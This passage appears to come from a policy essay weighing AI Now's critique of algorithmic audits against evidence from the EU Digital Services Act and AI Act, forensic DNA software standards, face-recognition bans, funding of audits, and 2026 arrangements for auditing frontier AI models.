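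The auditor must check the platform's compliance with the act's due-diligence duties and with any codes of conduct it has signed. Some duties are specific, such as keeping a searchable public archive of advertisements, but others are as broad as AI Now had warned. Article 34 requires the platform to assess "systemic risks", and Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) observe in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that the act does not specify how. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them.

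Before the platforms published their first audits in late 2024, Terzis and colleagues studied the law alongside the auditing industry's advertising and its submissions to official consultations. They expected traditional auditing firms to shape the practice, and feared that these firms would force ambitious research methods into standard routines, tight timetables and chains of subcontractors. This concern is similar to AI Now's worry about Deloitte. It was a forecast that can now be checked against the published reports.

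The European Commission can also investigate the platforms itself and fine them, whereas a negative audit opinion only obliges a platform to respond to the auditor's recommendations. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. It found that X deceived users by selling blue checkmarks to anyone without meaningfully verifying who they were, kept an inadequate advertising archive, and obstructed researchers' access to public data.

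All three findings concerned fairly definite duties. The Commission had also been investigating how X handled illegal content and the manipulation of information, which fall under the vaguer rules on systemic risk, and that inquiry continued. This fits AI Now's first premise, that a vague definition of harm makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. But the vagueness also slowed the regulator, so replacing auditors with inspectors would not remove the problem.

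The Commission fined X for acting as a gatekeeper to researchers' access, which weakens AI Now's objection that data-access mandates give companies that role. The final law also gives access to more people than AI Now feared. Article 40 reserves internal data for vetted researchers at research organisations, but also lets qualified researchers at non-profit bodies use a platform's public data. Outsiders still bear part of the burden of finding harm, but they now have a legal right to some of the data.

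### When the standard itself is weak

The usual answer to vague audit duties is a detailed standard. Forensic laboratories in the United States have one, called ASB 018, for software that analyses mixed DNA samples from crime scenes. The software compares a sample with a suspect's DNA and calculates how well the evidence fits one explanation, such as the suspect having contributed to the sample, compared with another. Before using the software in casework, a laboratory must carry out what is in effect a first-party audit, testing the software to establish which kinds of sample it can analyse reliably.

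*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five public reports of such tests with the standard. All five could count as compliant but fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve. Its drafters wanted laboratories to restrict their use of the software wherever testing had exposed failures, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. The standard allowed this because it often required them only to "address" or "consider" a matter.

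Five reports are a small sample, and a laboratory's records may not match what it did. The consequences could still be serious, because laboratories cite the standard in court, and at least one judge has counted compliance in favour of admitting the software's results. But federal courts in two other cases excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. A judge can use a good audit to keep out bad evidence if the audit states where the software stops being reliable.

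### Bans and their exceptions

The EU's AI Act has prohibited several uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 forbids employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans some kinds of social scoring and predictive policing, as well as scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet to build face recognition databases. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

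The ban on emotion recognition is narrower than the one AI Now wanted. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so an employer may still use software that infers workers' moods from their emails. The ban does not stop a call centre from analysing its customers' emotions, only its employees'.

Outside work and education, the act generally treats emotion recognition as "high-risk". Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the act's requirements. Hiring software is also high-risk, and its developer does the assessment itself, which makes it a first-party audit. For some other systems, an outside organisation must examine the documents.

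The act's history offers some evidence on whether audits crowd out bans. The Commission's original 2021 proposal relied on conformity assessments and did not prohibit emotion recognition. The European Parliament pushed for a ban during the negotiations, and part of it survived, so the earlier plan for assessments did not prevent a partial ban. But Parliament had also wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and border authorities, and the final law classed those uses as high-risk instead. The final text doesn't show whether having an assessment regime made that compromise easier or governments would have rejected the wider ban anyway.

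The act also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places in principle, but it lets member states authorise it to search for victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes. To use these exceptions, police must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, and they normally need approval from a court or an independent authority.

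The American city bans have had enforcement problems much like those of Local Law 144. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run face recognition searches for them at least five times since the city's 2019 ban. Police in Austin, Texas, had received search results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times since that city restricted the technology. The San Francisco department acknowledged that its requests broke the city's rules, but the city did not penalise it.

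Bans can also be repealed. New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for investigations of violent crime in 2022. The new rules still prohibited using it for general surveillance, but the Post reported in 2025 that a private camera network had been sending officers live alerts for two years when it recognised a wanted person. The police chief suspended the alerts shortly before the report appeared.

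Virginia comes closest to the displacement that AI Now describes. In 2021 the state barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it. A year later the legislature did so, provided the software had scored at least 98% accuracy in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with minimal differences between demographic groups. This does not prove that the test caused the reversal, since police had lobbied for the technology and might have won without it. But it shows how an accuracy standard can give legislators a respectable way to end a ban, even though some of the objections to police face recognition had never been about accuracy.

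## How audit advocates answered, and the arrival of audits for frontier AI

Audit advocates agree with AI Now about many of audits' faults but draw a different conclusion. They have made their case mostly in works about auditing in general, rather than in point-by-point replies to "Moving beyond audits". Some want to make auditors more independent, some see audits as evidence for courts and regulators to use, and some blame the faults on a shortage of money.

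### Making auditors independent

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, addressed several of AI Now's objections eight months before AI Now published them. They surveyed how audits are organised in other fields, including company accounts, nursing homes and car emissions, and looked for evidence on which arrangements work. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable. But they attributed this to auditors' lack of independence, poor access and missing standards, problems that other fields have at least partly fixed.

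The evidence on payment is especially strong. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay. This would turn a second-party audit into a third-party one if the auditor then had no contract with the company.

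They also propose a board to supervise auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants in 2002. The energy company Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and many people partly blamed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which Enron also paid for consulting. One later study found that the board's inspections improved audits by pushing weaker auditors out of the market. A board for AI could stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and a public register could list at least a summary of every audit's results.

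Raji and colleagues consider the lack of access the most serious weakness of AI audits. Every audit system they surveyed in other fields gives auditors some confidential information. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse access, because an auditor can often test a product without taking possession of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, tests face recognition software through an interface that protects the companies' models.

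They would also have auditors ask narrower questions. An auditor will struggle to give a useful answer to "Is there bias?" but can check whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act. Such audits closely resemble the regulators' inspections that AI Now approves of.

Some of the evidence may not apply to AI. An inspector can remeasure a car's exhaust and compare it with a legal limit, whereas two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a platform poses a "systemic risk". The reforms are therefore more promising for harms such as discrimination in hiring than for vaguer ones. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that very detailed standards can encourage box-ticking, and that better access may matter only if the auditor is also independent.

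They deliberately left open whether legislators, regulators or the industry itself should make these changes, and a critic can reasonably ask who would. In New York, vendors and employers lobbied to narrow the audit law before it passed. Such lobbying is a real problem, but bans face it too, and AI Now itself thinks companies object to bans more. The critics have a better reply in Gansky and McDonald, who ask whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly. Neither independence nor full access would help an auditor answer that question.

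The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, shares the worry about bad design. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The paper describes a wide range of current proposals, including audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, and a government body that would assess and approve AI systems before release. The last is nearly what AI Now recommends. A politician who supports "third-party assessment" may therefore be proposing either the kind of audit AI Now criticises or the kind of approval it wants.

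### Evidence for others to act on

Another answer is that critics expect too much of audits. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that an audit produces information but does not guarantee accountability, because regulators, courts or campaigners must then use that information. How useful the information is depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. For instance, data donated by real users of a social media feed is better evidence than data from simulated accounts, and makes the findings harder for the company to dispute.

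*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this works, reviewing 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 along with work by journalists, campaigners, law firms, regulators and consultancies. Only some of the audits led to any visible accountability. Journalists and campaigners had the clearest effects. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to the benefits of people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the legal group Foxglove helped stop the Home Office from using an algorithm to sort visa applications. Birhane and colleagues found it hard to identify much effect from the three auditing consultancies they studied.

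These cases count against the idea that audits necessarily hinder stronger measures, since outside scrutiny helped end the use of a system. They also suggest that AI Now's criticism applies better to paid consultants than to outsiders. But Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations outside academia, so their review can't show how often a typical journalistic investigation succeeds. They also define auditing broadly enough to include legal campaigns, and the lawsuit may have done more than the assessment to end the system's use.

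They agree with AI Now that "some societal impacts of AI are not amenable to audits". Their examples are the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power, which they think call for arguments about morality and rights. They cite AI Now's *Zero Trust AI Governance* but not its 2023 report, and they list AI Now among the organisations that conduct audits. They conclude that audits are one tool among several, which is AI Now's modest claim without the stronger one about audits crowding out other approaches.

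Critics reply that evidence is of little use unless somebody has the power and the will to act on it. The European Commission could fine X when it found violations, but New York's enforcement department barely looked for them. Auditors may also draw attention to whatever they can measure. Of the studies of products, models and algorithms that Birhane and colleagues collected, about a third mentioned bias in their abstracts, and only 14% mentioned accountability. A legislature that hears a lot about error rates and little about market power might regulate only error rates. This would be a subtler kind of displacement than the one AI Now describes, and Birhane and colleagues did not test whether it happens.

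### Who pays

AI Now objects that audits leave the work of finding harm to overburdened outsiders. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, reply in effect that the outsiders are overburdened because nobody has to pay them. The paper's search found fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits and assessments from the past decade for AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Britain, by contrast, had 524 firms supplying AI assurance goods and services in 2024, according to a government study.

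Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a professional interest in this argument, because they work with Eticas, which performs audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. Their count of audits also depends on what they include, and a stricter definition gives ten to fifteen. But even if they missed several audits for each one they found, most of the known systems would have no published audit.

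Their best example is an audit of a child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country. The system scores 3.9 million children, using 280 variables, and suggests alerts for those with the highest 5% of scores. Its reported performance was 0.94 on a measure of how well it ranks children by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But only about 3 children in 1,000 experienced the event that the system predicts, so it could do well on this measure mostly by giving low ranks to the many children who were never at risk. At the level that triggers an alert, it caught 73% of the real cases. In a group of 1,000 children, it would flag about 50, including roughly 2 of the 3 who experienced the event.

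The auditors also questioned what the system was predicting. It predicted which children would enter a protection programme that separated them from their families, although officials described it as finding children whose rights were at risk. The auditors tested five possible targets and found that the developers had picked this one because the model could predict it best, not because it came closest to the harm. Children who suffered serious abuse without coming to the agency's attention did not count as cases. The audit shows that auditors can challenge a system's objective if the audit's scope is wide enough, though critics often say that auditors accept the objective and only measure how well the system performs.

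The ministry received the report in March 2020, and the commissioning institutions never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone followed its recommendations, and they assume that the system is still running. Their argument that the gap is basically a funding problem is weaker because this audit had a sponsor and broad access to data, and the institutions could still withhold the report. Amnesty International had to abandon an audit of a government system in the Indian state of Telangana because it could not get access, and money would not have solved that problem either.

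Audit advocates have responded by calling on development banks, foundations and governments to make independent evaluation a condition of funding, and to require publication in the contract, before there are any findings to suppress. This would move some of the burden of proof to the developer, as AI Now wants, without waiting for a new law. It would do less to control large technology companies that don't need grants.

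Unlike a funder, a court can force access to a system. In 2022, after campaigners brought a constitutional challenge, court-ordered examinations of a face recognition system in Buenos Aires found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law restricted the system to that list. A court declared the system unconstitutional based on evidence from this audit.

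### From hiring software to frontier models

By 2026 much of the debate had moved to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the future auditors of frontier models to accounting firms. That comparison is also an argument for supervising the auditors, because Enron's accounting firm approved its misleading accounts.

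Galdon Clavell and Magaard are sceptical of the turn to frontier AI audits. They argue that tests of a frontier model take place as far as possible from the point where AI affects people, and that the new government AI safety institutes were not set up to monitor systems already in use. A model could pass every laboratory test and still end up inside a badly designed welfare system, so a government that paid only for these tests would miss most of the harms that AI Now wrote about in 2023. But an audit of one welfare system would reveal little about whether the underlying model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack.

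In a frontier AI audit, as defined in a detailed proposal from January 2026, an outside auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep but secure access to confidential information. Publishing everything could not replace this access, because some details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret.

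The proposal introduces four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how rigorous an audit is. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Publishing the level would make audit-washing harder, because a company could not easily pass off a brief test as a thorough investigation. But a company that can choose its level has an obvious reason to choose a cheap one, unless the law or a customer requires a higher one.

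Current practice falls well short of the higher levels. Outside evaluators of frontier models typically get limited access to the model, limited technical information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but only in general terms.

Many evaluators also depend on the companies for money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their funding brittle, because many are small organisations that can easily come to rely on the developers they assess. The Federation of American Scientists objects that safety claims still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, which applies the lesson of the environmental trial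 to frontier AI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

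The accord is voluntary. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text left open the possibility of future regulation.

It had no deadlines until the White House published some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

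The list sets no deadline for the auditors and does not specify what they should examine, what qualifications they need or whether the public will see their reports. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of an answer to "who audits the AI auditors?" a giant loophole. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from an accreditation rule, but the criticism matches what Raji and colleagues found in other fields, where accreditation was universal whenever companies chose and paid their own auditors.

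Oddly, the accord also requires a company to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the controls, and the company writes those standards itself. This clearly illustrates AI Now's first premise, that without an agreed definition of harm, a company can choose the scope that threatens it least. An auditor could still do a good job, but the accord does little to make that likely.

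It is harder to tell whether the accord also displaces stronger rules. Duball reports that the United States will stick to a self-regulatory framework after the talks, and the administration offered audits as a response to public concern. Both facts fit AI Now's warning that audits can lend legitimacy to an industry without constraining it. But neither shows that the administration would have supported binding rules if the companies had refused to sign.

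### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories have gone further than the accord's list requires. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to what Anthropic employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

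OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

These terms are much better than those of many earlier second-party audits. HireVue released its full audit report only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement, whereas METR can publish criticism that Anthropic dislikes. Evaluators who work inside a company can also learn which tests its staff ran and which results worried them. An outsider with access only to the finished product would probably never learn this.

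AI Now's complaint about gatekeeping still applies, though less strongly. The companies decided whom to admit, and OpenAI has a say in what each group examines. Some redaction is reasonable, because a report could otherwise reveal how to steal or misuse a model. But readers cannot tell whether a company has removed a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one. An evaluator could help by stating how much the company removed and whether the evaluator agreed. Delaying a report could matter more than redacting it if the company released the model in the meantime, because the public would learn of a problem only after the model was in use.

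The arrangements also leave out much of what AI Now cares about. An evaluator who studies whether a model could escape human control is not studying whether its developer has too much market power or whether employers should use it to monitor workers. That is fair if somebody else examines those questions, but it becomes a problem if the company or the government cites the safety evaluation as proof that the public needs no other protection.

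Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. AI Now has also pointed to finance as a possible guide for regulating general-purpose models. But a bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic decides how to respond.
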